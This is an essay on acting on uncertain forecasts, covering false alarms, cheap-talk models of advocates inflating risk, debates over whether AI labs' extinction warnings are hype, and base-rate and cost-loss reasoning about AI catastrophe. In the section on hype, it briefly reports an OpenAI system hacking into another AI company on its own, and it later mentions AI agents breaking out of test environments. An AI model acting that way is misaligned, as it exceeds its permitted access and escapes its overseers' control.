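A forecaster who decides when to issue a warning also decides, in effect, how many false alarms everyone should tolerate. Lim and colleagues note that Mark Roulston and Leonard Smith made this point in 2004 and observed that a probability forecast leaves the choice to its users. For example, a family in a mobile home has farther to go to reach shelter than a family with a basement, but also much more to lose by staying put, so the two families may need to act at different probabilities.

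Giving a probability should also damage trust less than giving only an instruction. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of ice and the roads stay dry, she was not wrong, but an instruction to salt the roads would look like a mistake. The headline conclusion of the press release for LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment was that warnings are most effective when they include the probability.

In another laboratory experiment, built on the cost-loss rule, probabilities were better at getting participants to take precautions, while flat recommendations were better at getting them to carry on as normal when no precaution was needed. Flat recommendations to take precautions suffered more from the cry-wolf effect because they sounded more certain than they were. Forecasts that combined a probability with a recommendation had most of the advantages of both. The experimenters found little evidence that explaining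 how the risk had led to the recommendation could substitute for giving the probability.

Some people find probabilities hard to use. In a survey of 1,004 people in Germany, most misread a probability forecast as a definite prediction. They also greatly underestimated the uncertainty in forecasts that gave no probability, so leaving it out would not have prevented misunderstanding. In other road-salting experiments, people who were better with numbers made better decisions with at least some types of forecast.

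Tornadoes raise a further difficulty because the accurate probability for any one house is so small. Someone who hears "less than 1 in 400" may decide not to take shelter, even though that risk is high enough to justify going down to the basement. Telling people to take shelter as well as giving them the number might prevent this. However, the results of these experiments may not carry over to real tornado warnings, because the participants were salting imaginary roads or playing for points, whereas recent tornado warnings have given people about a quarter of an hour to act.

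## Do advocates overstate the chance of catastrophe, and does it cost them credibility?

A forecaster can leave the decision to her audience, but an advocate wants a particular decision, so she has a reason to state a higher probability than she believes. Her listeners know this and may discount even her honest estimates.

### Why listeners discount a warning

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models advice from an expert who knows more than the listener but has slightly different goals. Economists call such advice cheap talk because the expert can say anything without penalty and the listener can't check it.

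In a simple version of the model, an official chooses how strict to make a safety rule, on a scale from 0 to 100. He wants the strictness to match the percentage chance of disaster, so a 40% chance calls for a strictness of 40. Before he hears any advice, he considers every chance from 0% to 100% equally likely. His adviser knows the chance but wants the rule to be 10 points stricter than the official does. Each suffers a loss equal to the square of the distance between the strictness chosen and the strictness they want.

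If the official believed whatever he heard, an adviser with a credence of 40% would say 50%. He would learn to subtract 10, so she would say 60%, and so on. She therefore can't credibly report an exact number. She can credibly tell him only whether her credence is above or below 30%. When she says "low", he sets strictness at 15, the middle of the range from 0 to 30, and when she says "high", he sets it at 65. If her credence is exactly 30%, she wants a strictness of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. With a lower credence she prefers to say "low", and with a higher one "high", so she has no reason to lie.

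To find the dividing line t for any other gap, let b be the extra strictness she wants, with everything on a scale from 0 to 1. At the line, what she wants must be halfway between the two rules she could get:

t + b = ½ × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2],

which gives t = 1/2 − 2b. If b is small enough, she can convey more than two ranges. She can convey n of them only if 2n(n − 1)b is less than 1. The table gives the best the two can do. The typical error is the square root of the official's average squared error.

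| Extra strictness the adviser wants | What she can credibly convey | Official's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | The exact chance | 0 points |
| 2 points | 0–4%, 4–16%, 16–36%, 36–64% or 64–100% | 8 points |
| 5 points | 0–13%, 13–47% or 47–100% | 13 points |
| 10 points | 0–30% or 30–100% | 18 points |
| 25 points or more | Nothing | 29 points |

The ranges are narrowest at the bottom of the scale. An adviser who favours caution has little reason to call a risk small unless she thinks it is, so the official learns most from her when she says a risk is small. Her bias also hurts her. With a gap of 10 points, the rule typically ends up 20 points from the one she wants, whereas it would always be 10 points away if she could bind herself to tell the truth.

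Lecture notes on cheap talk from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the two extremes. Full honesty is possible when the speaker and listener want the same thing, and talk is useless when one's gain is always the other's loss.

An honest adviser loses influence if the official mistakes her for an advocate. Suppose she believes 10% and says 10%, but he assumes she raised her figure because she treats underestimates as three times as bad as overestimates. He divides her odds by three to correct for this and arrives at 3.6%. If his threshold for acting is 5%, he does nothing, although her estimate justified acting.

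Real advocates can damage their reputations by lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a range and facts that a speaker can withhold but not falsify at the other. Public warnings about catastrophe probably fall in between, since a scientist can lose her reputation over a false statement of fact, but nobody can check how likely she really thinks a catastrophe is.

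### Schneider's "double ethical bind"

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described this problem from his own position as a scientist speaking to the public in a 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine. He said scientists have a duty to tell the whole truth, including "all the doubts, the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts", but are also human beings who want to reduce the risk of a disastrous change in the climate. Doing that, he said, takes public support, which takes media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios," he said, and "make little mention of any doubts we might have". He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. He said each scientist had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest, and added, "I hope that means being both."

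Critics often left out the ending. Julian Simon, a well-known opponent of environmental pessimism, went further. In March 1996 he quoted Schneider in the newsletter of the American Physical Society as saying that scientists should consider "stretching the truth". Schneider had never said it, and Simon told the editor about the error after the issue had gone to print.

Schneider replied that he had been complaining about soundbites, which are too short to cover every caveat or every plausible threat. He recommended metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, backed by longer articles and books for anyone who wants the details. He also urged scientists to tell their audiences that "what are the odds" is a scientific question and "what to do" is a value choice.

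The full quotation shows that Schneider wasn't recommending lies. But he did accept that publicity requires scientists to play down their doubts, which can mislead people as badly as a false number. A scientist who thinks the chance of a disaster is between 1% and 20%, and mentions only the 20%, has said nothing untrue. Schneider's longer articles and books would correct the impression, but only for people who read them.

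### What failed forecasts do to trust

Rode and Fischbeck (2021) reviewed forecasts of climate catastrophe in *Apocalypse now?* and found that those mentioning uncertainty had a smaller presence online. Scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than non-scientists did, so Rode and Fischbeck suggest that the media's preference for non-scientists may be a bias against uncertainty rather than against science. It is also possible that forecasts mentioning uncertainty get less attention because fewer of them come from famous campaigners, who attract attention whether or not they hedge. Either way, the public hears more from people who sound certain, so it could get an exaggerated picture even if every forecaster said exactly what she believed.

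Rode and Fischbeck also think that scientists who want to appear unanimous may make a catastrophe seem more serious but themselves less believable. There is little direct evidence on how much trust advocates lose when a predicted catastrophe doesn't happen. The weather experiments show that false alarms can reduce compliance, but participants saw the result of every forecast within minutes. A forecast of apocalypse may take decades to fail, and there are no earlier cases to compare it with. Rode and Fischbeck also point out that people can only ever observe such a forecast failing.

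When an advocate warns of a small chance of disaster and none follows, that is very weak evidence that she overstated the risk. Suppose she gives a 10% chance, and a listener wonders whether the evidence supports 10% or only 1%. The absence of a disaster was 90% likely on the first view and 99% likely on the second, so it raises the odds that she overstated the risk by a factor of only 1.1. Ten separate warnings of this kind with no disaster raise those odds by a factor of 2.6, and thirty raise them by a factor of 17. If she had said 90% instead, a single warning with no disaster would raise them by a factor of about ten. People who predict near-certain doom by a given year should therefore lose credibility quickly if the year passes without it.

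### Are AI warnings advertising?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but held back the full version, saying people might use it to produce misleading text in bulk. Critics accused the company of seeking publicity. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, reporting no strong evidence of misuse. This outcome does little to show that the warning was hype, because OpenAI had warned of possible misuse without estimating its probability. A nine-month delay can be reasonable even if misuse is quite unlikely.

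In March 2023 Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and many AI researchers signed an open letter that warned of "profound risks to society and humanity" and called for a pause in developing more powerful systems. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, uses the letter to make the latest warnings sound familiar. But the signatories were asking for a precaution, so three and a half years without a catastrophe don't make the letter a failed forecast.

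The latest round of this debate began on 8 September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it may wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and that they don't say so as a marketing stunt. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as people intend, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

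Serazio, a professor of communication, argues that such warnings can be real and still work as advertising, "intentional or not". Companies that need enormous investment benefit if investors think their technology is powerful, and warning that it could end civilization makes it sound powerful. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, likewise argues that these warnings impress investors. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) adds that they distract people from the damage AI is already doing. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, calls them "criti-hype", or self-criticism so overblown that it promotes the product, and argues that they leave the public unsure what to believe.

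A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to give a statement less weight. But if Anthropic's staff would put the chance of catastrophe at 10% whatever they believed, their statement is no evidence, and a listener should neither raise nor lower his own estimate because of it. Critics need separate grounds for thinking the risk is small.

Jones lists failed predictions, such as Bill Gates's promise in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years and Musk's that people would reach Mars within ten. These boasts are a reason to doubt technology executives about how soon a powerful AI will arrive, and a weaker reason to doubt that it would be dangerous. Jones also writes that fears of losing control have not come to pass. But Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that an OpenAI system hacked into another AI company on its own three months before Jones wrote.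 That incident was a loss of control, though far less serious than extinction.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts that many of the people giving these warnings believe them. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he objects that they are experts in the technology, not in how the world works, and that nobody has explained convincingly how a superintelligent machine would go from having a motive to killing every human. He also thinks a decade of such talk has made the AI companies richer, because investors put in billions more after each alarm. The timing alone doesn't show that the alarms caused the investment, since the systems were also getting better. His doubts about the route to extinction are more useful than the charge of hype because they bear on the probability of catastrophe.

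### Reasons to understate the risk

Advocates and companies also have reasons to give low numbers. Coxon wrote in his resignation posts, which Marcus reproduces, that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 60% may say 10% because she expects an audience that puts it at 1% to dismiss her as a crank. A company that sells AI to hospitals and banks has commercial reasons to seem safe, and a high number from its chief executive makes regulation more likely.

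On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to bar the companies from further developing their most advanced models under California's law against unfair business practices, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) found no ruling as of the following day.

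The companies' own warnings are a large part of the case. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the plaintiffs write that the companies assign "intolerably high odds" to extreme devastation, and add: "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." They quote Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, as saying in 2015 that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", though he went on to say that there would be great companies in the meantime. They also cite Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of about a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly".

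That phrase covers more than extinction. The plaintiffs write that the threat includes a large-scale biological attack, but they take the 25% from a September 2025 news article and the biological attack from a July 2023 one. A reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that Amodei had given a probability for such an attack.

If judges accept such statements as evidence, executives would have a strong reason to stop giving numbers or to give lower ones. High numbers would then be more believable, because anyone who still gave one would be taking a legal risk.

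Securities law, however, gives a company's lawyers good reason to list even remote risks, because shareholders can sue a company that hides one. Anthropic's registration statement, which a company files before selling shares to the public, has more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, and Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* notes that they include "existential risks to humanity". The plaintiffs cite an amended version, in which Anthropic warned that the harm from an AI catastrophe could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. That warning concerns the size of the loss and gives no information about its probability.

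Caution also carries legal risk. Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, which face a lawsuit for refusing to stop, also face an antitrust suit from AI users in two states. The users allege that the companies broke competition law by publicly agreeing to slow down, or "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

### Telling belief from exaggeration

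A critic who says an advocate exaggerates has to show that the advocate states a higher probability than she believes. A high estimate isn't enough, because people who expect an AI catastrophe are more likely to spend their careers warning about it. Advocates' estimates would therefore be higher than average even if all of them were honest. Some of those honest estimates may still be badly wrong, but a critic would have to show that with evidence about the risk itself.

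Comparing what someone tells different audiences is more informative. If the warnings were sales talk, the same people should sound calmer in private, but Coxon reports that they sound more alarmed. This is one man's account of private conversations, although Hubinger publicly backed it. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Internal messages would be better evidence, and the November lawsuit may reveal some if it gets far enough. Any comparison has to use estimates of the same event over the same period. One person could consistently give both Amodei's 25% and Hubinger's "more than 10%", because the first is for the future going very badly and the second is for everyone dying.

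Unlike most warnings, Hubinger's estimate has both a probability and a deadline, but its outcome will be a single data point. Advocates could build a track record sooner by forecasting smaller events, such as how often AI agents will break out of test environments in the next year. If someone's forecasts of those events are repeatedly too high, their estimate of extinction risk is probably too high as well.

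Bets are of limited help in showing how likely someone thinks extinction is, because nobody could collect the winnings if it happened. A sceptic could get around this by lending a worried researcher $1,000 now, which she repays with interest in ten years if humanity is still here. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction by then, she should be willing to pay about one percentage point a year more than the normal interest rate. But people accept slightly expensive loans for many other reasons, so her taking the loan would be little evidence of what she believes about extinction.

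The two sides also have to agree on what to bet about. Simon offered to bet environmentalists that any trend in human welfare would improve. When Schneider and his colleague Paul Ehrlich named 15 environmental trends they expected to get worse, Simon declined, saying he did not bet on physical conditions such as the state of the ozone layer.

Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had resigned after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still has shares in OpenAI, which would also gain if talk of extinction attracts investors to AI. Even so, giving up the Anthropic shares is fairly good evidence that he believes what he says, though not that he is right.

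OpenAI has also taken the expensive step of pausing training of its most capable models until it has further safeguards, Claims Journal reports. But the company announced the pause after Florida had asked a judge to restrict its work, so it may have been responding to legal pressure as much as to fear of its models.

People can believe their own warnings about AI and still go on building it. The cost-loss rule doesn't justify an expensive precaution that hardly works, however likely the disaster. Coxon says his former colleagues carry on because they think a competitor will move faster if they stop. If they are right, a company that stopped alone would prevent almost none of the expected loss.

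That defence doesn't work for a company that opposes rules that would also bind its competitors. Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* describes Public Citizen's response to an open letter about AI threats from dozens of technology firms, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Public Citizen accuses the large AI companies of fighting "tooth and nail against meaningful regulation" and then crying for help. A company might believe its warning and still oppose a particular law as useless or badly written. But if it opposed every rule that would slow it and its competitors equally, it would be hard to believe that it took a 10% chance of extinction seriously.

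## When does a low base rate justify ignoring a risk?

Sceptics often argue that nobody needs to slow down for AI, because people also feared genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider, a giant particle accelerator near Geneva, and no disaster followed. This argument makes two inferences, and either can be right when the other is wrong. It infers from the low base rate that an AI disaster is unlikely, then infers from this that nobody needs to take precautions.

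### What a clean record proves

Suppose developers have released 200 AI models and none has caused a catastrophe. If every release carried the same independent risk p, the chance of such a record would be (1 − p)²⁰⁰. That chance is still 5% when p is about 1.5%, so at the usual 95% level of confidence the record can't rule out a risk of 1.5% per release. For n clean trials, the upper bound solves

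(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it when they read about an operation with no complications. Even after 30 perfect operations, the complication rate could be about 10%.

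The bound is the top of the plausible range. For a best estimate, the traditional formula is Laplace's rule, which starts by treating every value of p from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n clean trials, the probability of the event on the next one is

∫p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. For 200 releases, that is about 0.5%.

Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of catastrophe before the first trial, but anyone who knows something about the danger can usually start from a better guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) uses the example of a new dye for medical scans. The old dye caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new dye had a reaction. The paper's starting estimate for the new dye had the old dye's risk as its average,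 with a 95% chance that the new risk was less than five times as high.

| Method | Risk per patient |
|---|---|
| Rule of three (upper bound) | 1.8% |
| Laplace's rule (best estimate) | 0.6% |
| Starting from the old dye (upper bound) | 0.11% |
| Starting from the old dye (best estimate) | 0.022% |

The last figure is so low because most of the risk in the starting estimate came from a small chance that the new dye was far worse than the old one. The 167 healthy patients made that chance much smaller.

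Winkler and his colleagues want analysts to use "candid" estimates instead of "conservative" ones, because a cautious input can make a danger look smaller. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare genetic disorders, after about 13,000 others had correctly tested negative. The rule of three puts the test's false-positive rate at no more than 0.023%. Using that upper limit, the chance that she had the disorder is below 2%. Using the researchers' best estimate of the rate, 1 in 14,000, the chance is above 5%.

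Adding cautious bounds together also gives too pessimistic a total, according to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*. Suppose engineers watch 200 runs of a system for ten kinds of accident and see none. Each kind then has an upper bound of 1.5%, and the ten bounds add up to 15%. But because none of the 200 runs had an accident of any of the ten kinds, the bound for any accident at all is still 1.5%.

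A clean record justifies less confidence about a long period ahead than about a short one. On Laplace's assumptions, after n trials without an event, the chance of at least one event in the next m trials is m/(n + m + 1). After 200 clean releases, that chance is about 9% for the next 20 releases and about 50% for the next 200.

### Which past cases count?

Anyone using these formulas must first decide what counts as a trial. The counts below are invented round numbers, and none of the cases ended in catastrophe.

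| Class of past cases | Clean cases | Laplace's estimate for the next case |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with chatbots | 1 billion | 1 in a billion |
| Releases of AI models | 200 | 0.5% |
| Technologies that experts feared | 20 | 4.5% |
| AI systems better than people at everything | 0 | 50% |

The low risk in the first row can still add up. If the next model has a billion conversations, each one could go wrong, and the formula for m trials puts the total risk at about 50%. The other rows differ because they reflect different views of what a future AI system would resemble, and counting can't settle which view is right.

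Even a large amount of data can give an unreliable estimate of an extreme risk. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks whose death tolls closely followed a simple curve. Extending the curve to the whole human population gives a chance of about 3 in a billion that terrorists will cause extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this figure seriously, because the data cover three orders of magnitude and the extension covers seven more. If the curve bent down only slightly, the estimate would be at least a thousand times lower. Estimating AI risk from a similar count of deaths would probably also give a very low figure, but the count would cover today's systems rather than the later ones that people worry about.

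Precautions can also be the reason a base rate is low. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, mock the idea of relaxing airline safety because few planes have crashed lately. US airlines have fewer than one fatal crash in 25 million flights. Passengers should find that rate reassuring, but regulators can infer very little from it about how many planes would crash without inspections.

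The first step is sound when there are many comparable cases and nothing important has changed. titotal imagines someone who knows little about volcanoes and, out of humility, gives a 5% chance of a giant Yellowstone eruption within 50 years. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Geologists have a long record of a process that hardly changes, so ignorance was a poor reason to pick 5%.

The feared technologies that turned out harmless are also evidence. If each had a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe, we would expect about ten catastrophes among the twenty in the table. But twenty cases can't support a very low estimate by themselves. Laplace's rule gives 4.5%, and the upper bound is 14%. A sceptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million needs other reasons, such as an argument that the systems can't do what people fear.

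### From a low credence to doing nothing

A person with a credence of 0.5% still has to compare it with a decision threshold. In the earlier example of a company deciding whether to delay a release, the manager's threshold was 10% and the official's was 0.5%. If both rely on the 200 clean releases, the manager should release the model, and the official's credence is almost exactly at the threshold. The official should use the best estimate rather than the 1.5% bound, because the threshold already reflects the harm to patients.

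Cheaper precautions have their own thresholds. Suppose a two-day check would cost $20,000 and prevent 1% of the damage. At the manager's estimated loss of $1 billion, the threshold for the check is 0.2%, so the manager should order it even though the three-month delay isn't worthwhile. A low base rate justifies ignoring a risk completely only if the resulting credence is below the threshold for every available precaution.

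### Do people round small chances down to zero?

Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues (1977), in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses*, found that people bought more insurance against likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. One experiment used six urns, each containing 1,000 balls. In the first urn, one ball would make people lose 1,000 points if drawn. In the last, 250 balls would each make them lose 4 points. The insurance premium was always 1 point, equal to the expected loss. One explanation is that people refuse to protect themselves against anything less likely than some cutoff. Unlike C/L, such a cutoff doesn't depend on the size of the loss.

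Kunreuther and Slovic (1977), in *Economics, Psychology and Protective Behavior*, report similar results from interviews with 2,055 homeowners in flood-prone areas and 1,006 in earthquake-prone areas. Many knew nothing about disaster insurance or misunderstood its terms. A large number of the uninsured expected no government aid after a disaster, so hope of a bailout doesn't explain their choice. Kunreuther and Slovic suggest that people have a "finite reservoir of concern" and would get nothing done if they worried about every remote danger. That is a fair point, and the attention a precaution takes should count toward its cost, C. But it justifies ignoring many small hazards better than it justifies ignoring one that could destroy the house.

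Later experiments weakened or reversed the 1977 result. Theil (2000), in *To Insure or not to Insure?*, gave 118 students in Vienna similar choices, but used sums of money instead of points and losses per thousand instead of urns. About 60% insured against the rarest and largest loss, compared with 28% for the most common and smallest. Theil calls the original finding an artefact of its design. But he changed two features at once, so we can't tell which one mattered, and 40% of his students still turned down fairly priced insurance against the worst loss. *Insurance decisions for low-probability losses* (2009) also found that people bought more insurance against rarer losses. In an online experiment with Dutch homeowners, about four in five of those analysed would pay something to insure against a flood with a 1-in-10,000 chance. It therefore seems that only a minority of people round small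 risks down to zero, and that whether they do depends on how researchers present the choice.

People who skip a precaution don't necessarily think the danger is tiny. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) found that people overestimated how often rare causes of death occur. *Divergence between individual perceptions and objective indicators of tail risks* (Botzen, Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan, 2015) found that residents of New York's floodplain overestimated the probability of extreme floods. If people who overestimate a risk still skip the precaution, their mistake is in deciding how to act on the probability, and a more alarming probability may not change what they do. In experiments, people also tend to give small probabilities too much weight when they read about them and too little when they learn them from a series of trials. Someone who has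 used a chatbot safely every day for three years has learned about its risks through repeated experience, and so may give them too little weight.

Kunreuther and Slovic mention that describing the risk over a longer period worked as a remedy in the laboratory. A flood with a 1% chance each year has a 22% chance of happening at least once in 25 years. The higher figure may put the risk above the cutoff below which a homeowner doesn't think about it, but it isn't by itself a reason to buy insurance, since she would also pay 25 annual premiums.

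### COVID-19 in February 2020

Both steps went wrong in the early coverage of COVID-19. Alexander quotes a tweet from the news site Vox: "Is this going to be a deadly pandemic? No." The ten US cases that reassured people were weak evidence of how many there would be in March, because infections can multiply quickly. Alexander compares that reassurance to saying there is no need to panic because the asteroid is still several weeks away.

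A low credence was defensible at the time. The US stock market reached a record high on 12 February, and superforecasters gave the 3% estimate described earlier. But that estimate covered only the following month. A forecaster could, without contradiction, give 3% to such a fast surge and a much higher probability to a pandemic that took until summer to surge.

Alexander asks journalists what probability they had in mind when they said the virus probably wouldn't be a disaster. If it was 10%, he argues, the headline should have announced a 10% chance of a pandemic that would wreck the world economy and kill hundreds of thousands. At 10%, a precaution that prevents half the loss is worth up to 5% of the full loss, and at 3% it is worth up to 1.5%. Even a 3% chance would easily have justified buying more masks and tests. It is less clear whether it would have justified closing schools in February,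 because closures cost far more and nobody knew how well they would work.

A forecaster told UnHerd that governments should prepare for the 95% outcome rather than the 50% one. If losses are proportional to the size of the error, this implies that preparing too little is 19 times as bad as preparing too much by the same amount.

Health agencies made a related mistake about r, the share of the loss that a precaution prevents. Few good randomized trials had tested whether masks stop the spread of disease, and Alexander says officials treated "not proven" as "doesn't work". He would have given masks perhaps an 80% chance of working and recommended them because they cost little. He accepts that doctors have good reasons to insist on trials in normal times, since treatments that seemed sensible have killed people.

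COVID-19 is a convenient example because the disaster happened. A government that prepares for every threat with a 10% chance of happening also pays for the many preparations that turn out unnecessary.

### Conservative predictions and conservative decisions

Rob Bensinger, who writes about AI risk, thinks the word "conservative" makes it easier to confuse estimating a probability with deciding how cautious to be. He borrows an example that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject, gave in 2001. When planning a toll bridge, the conservative assumption about revenue is that half as many drivers as expected will use it, while for the engineers it is that ten times as many will, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. The engineers design for that load so that the bridge will stay up if the forecast is wrong, even though they don't expect that many trucks.

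A developer who skips safeguards because AI is predicted to have modest effects is taking a gamble, even if the prediction sounds conservative. Bensinger thinks disaster is very likely, and says that extinction from AI should not get major attention if it is very unlikely. He criticizes researchers whose estimates fall between these extremes. In a 2022 survey, 48% of researchers who had recently published at two leading machine learning conferences gave at least a 10% chance that the long-term effects of advanced AI would be extremely bad, and he saw little sign that they acted accordingly.

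A commenter objected that only about 17% of the researchers had answered the survey, and that a number given in a survey may not be a credence. In the commenter's view, many researchers distrust abstract arguments that lack direct evidence, and they do not seriously consider extinction. The commenter found Bensinger's distinction useful for the advice on masks but doubted that it explained the disagreement over AI.

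If the commenter is right, Bensinger has accused these researchers of the wrong mistake. Distrust of abstract arguments can be a good reason for assigning a risk a low probability. But a researcher who has never estimated the risk is still choosing whether to build the system. Building it is sensible only if the risk is below some threshold, and not having considered the risk doesn't show that it is.

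### Can a good yes-or-no forecast still mislead?

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who studies extreme events, objects to relying on the probability of a single event. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, describes a trader who tells his boss that the market will probably rise, although he has bet on a fall. Both make sense if there is a 70% chance of a 1% rise and a 30% chance of a 10% fall, because the expected change is then a fall of 2.3%.

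Disasters also vary in size. Let X be the number of deaths and K a threshold, such as 1 million. The expected number of deaths from disasters above the threshold is

K × P(X > K) + ∫ P(X > x) dx,

with the integral running from K upwards. Someone who multiplies the probability of passing the threshold by the threshold gets only the first term. In many kinds of disaster, the chance of more than x deaths falls roughly in proportion to 1/x^α for large x, where a smaller α means that extreme cases are more common. The total is then α/(α − 1) times the first term. Suppose there is a 1% chance of more than 1 million deaths, which makes the first term 10,000. The total is 15,000 if α is 3 and about 77,000 if α is 1.15.

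If α is 1 or less, the total is infinite, and Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo cite an estimate below 1 for pandemics. Capping deaths at the world's population makes the total finite, but it is still about 100,000 when α is 1. They conclude that society should demand "evidence of no harm" when a danger can multiply and threaten everyone, as a contagious disease can. They also call the use of forecasting tournaments to assess extreme risks a "masquerade".

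Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the superforecasters, replied with two colleagues in *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022). The tournaments, they say, were meant to improve intelligence analysts' answers to questions that would soon be settled, about events with a probability between roughly 10% and 90%, and were never meant to measure extreme risks. In signal detection terms, Tetlock is trying to improve discrimination, while Taleb is concerned with where to set the alarm. Tetlock and his colleagues put d′, the measure of discrimination, at very roughly 1.0 for superforecasters and 0.5 for ordinary forecasters. To catch 84% of real dangers, superforecasters would have to accept false alarms in 50% of harmless cases, and ordinary forecasters in 67%.

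They concede that the advantage probably shrinks as events get rarer, and that nobody had tested by how much. But they argue that Taleb needs probabilities too, because he accepts that some claims of catastrophic risk are frivolous. Without some judgment of likelihood, anyone with a frightening enough story could block genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider.

In *The Probability Conflation* (2023), Taleb, Richman and colleagues rejected the truce. The two sides disagree about whether a 2013 paper by Taleb and Tetlock had called their approaches complementary. Taleb's side argues that skill at predicting whether a threshold will be passed provides "no information" about the expected loss beyond it, since a change in the distribution can make events beyond the threshold rarer but much worse. They ask what practical difference raising the estimated chance of a conflict in the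 South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make. Tetlock's side had asked what a prudent president would have done in late 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10%.

Both examples are fair, because a better forecast changes a decision only when the estimate crosses somebody's threshold for acting. Many precautions are worth taking at 10% but not at 1%, and few have a threshold between 15% and 17%. But "no information" goes too far. The expected loss above K equals the probability of passing K multiplied by the average size of the disasters that pass it. If that average stays the same, a tenfold rise in the probability means a tenfold rise in the expected loss. Taleb is right that the average can be enormous and very uncertain, so a forecaster who gives only the probability leaves out information needed for the decision.

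His objection therefore applies to a forecast of an "AI catastrophe" that could mean a million deaths or any larger number. It applies much less to a forecast of human extinction, because the death toll can't go any higher.

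## How much caution does a small chance of catastrophe justify?

Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, but take only $1 million as a worldwide figure, which makes the loss $8 quadrillion. Suppose also that a safety measure would remove a tenth of the risk, however large the risk is. By the cost-loss rule, a measure that costs $100 billion is worthwhile when the credence is above

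$100 billion / (0.1 × $8 quadrillion) = 1/8,000.

At a cost of $10 trillion, the threshold is 1.25%. Someone who puts the risk at 1% should therefore support the $100 billion measure and reject the $10 trillion one, and does not need to inflate their estimate to argue for the cheaper measure.

The next table changes only how well the measure works.

| Share of the risk removed | Threshold at $100 billion | Threshold at $10 trillion |
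|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 40,000 | 0.25% |
| 10% | 1 in 8,000 | 1.25% |
| 1% | 1 in 800 | 12.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.25% | Never worthwhile |

The rule multiplies p(doom) by the share of the risk that the measure removes, so mistaking 1% for 10% in either estimate makes the result ten times too large.

### How much should a country spend?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from the same kind of calculation. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person. Jones also points to COVID-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

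His model has a single extinction risk that arrives after ten years, and people can spend part of their income beforehand to reduce it. In the baseline, the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and future generations are given no weight. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. The best policy in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

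Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs and zero in the other third, where the risk was low or the spending did little good. If the spending is only a fifth as effective as in the baseline, the best level falls to zero.

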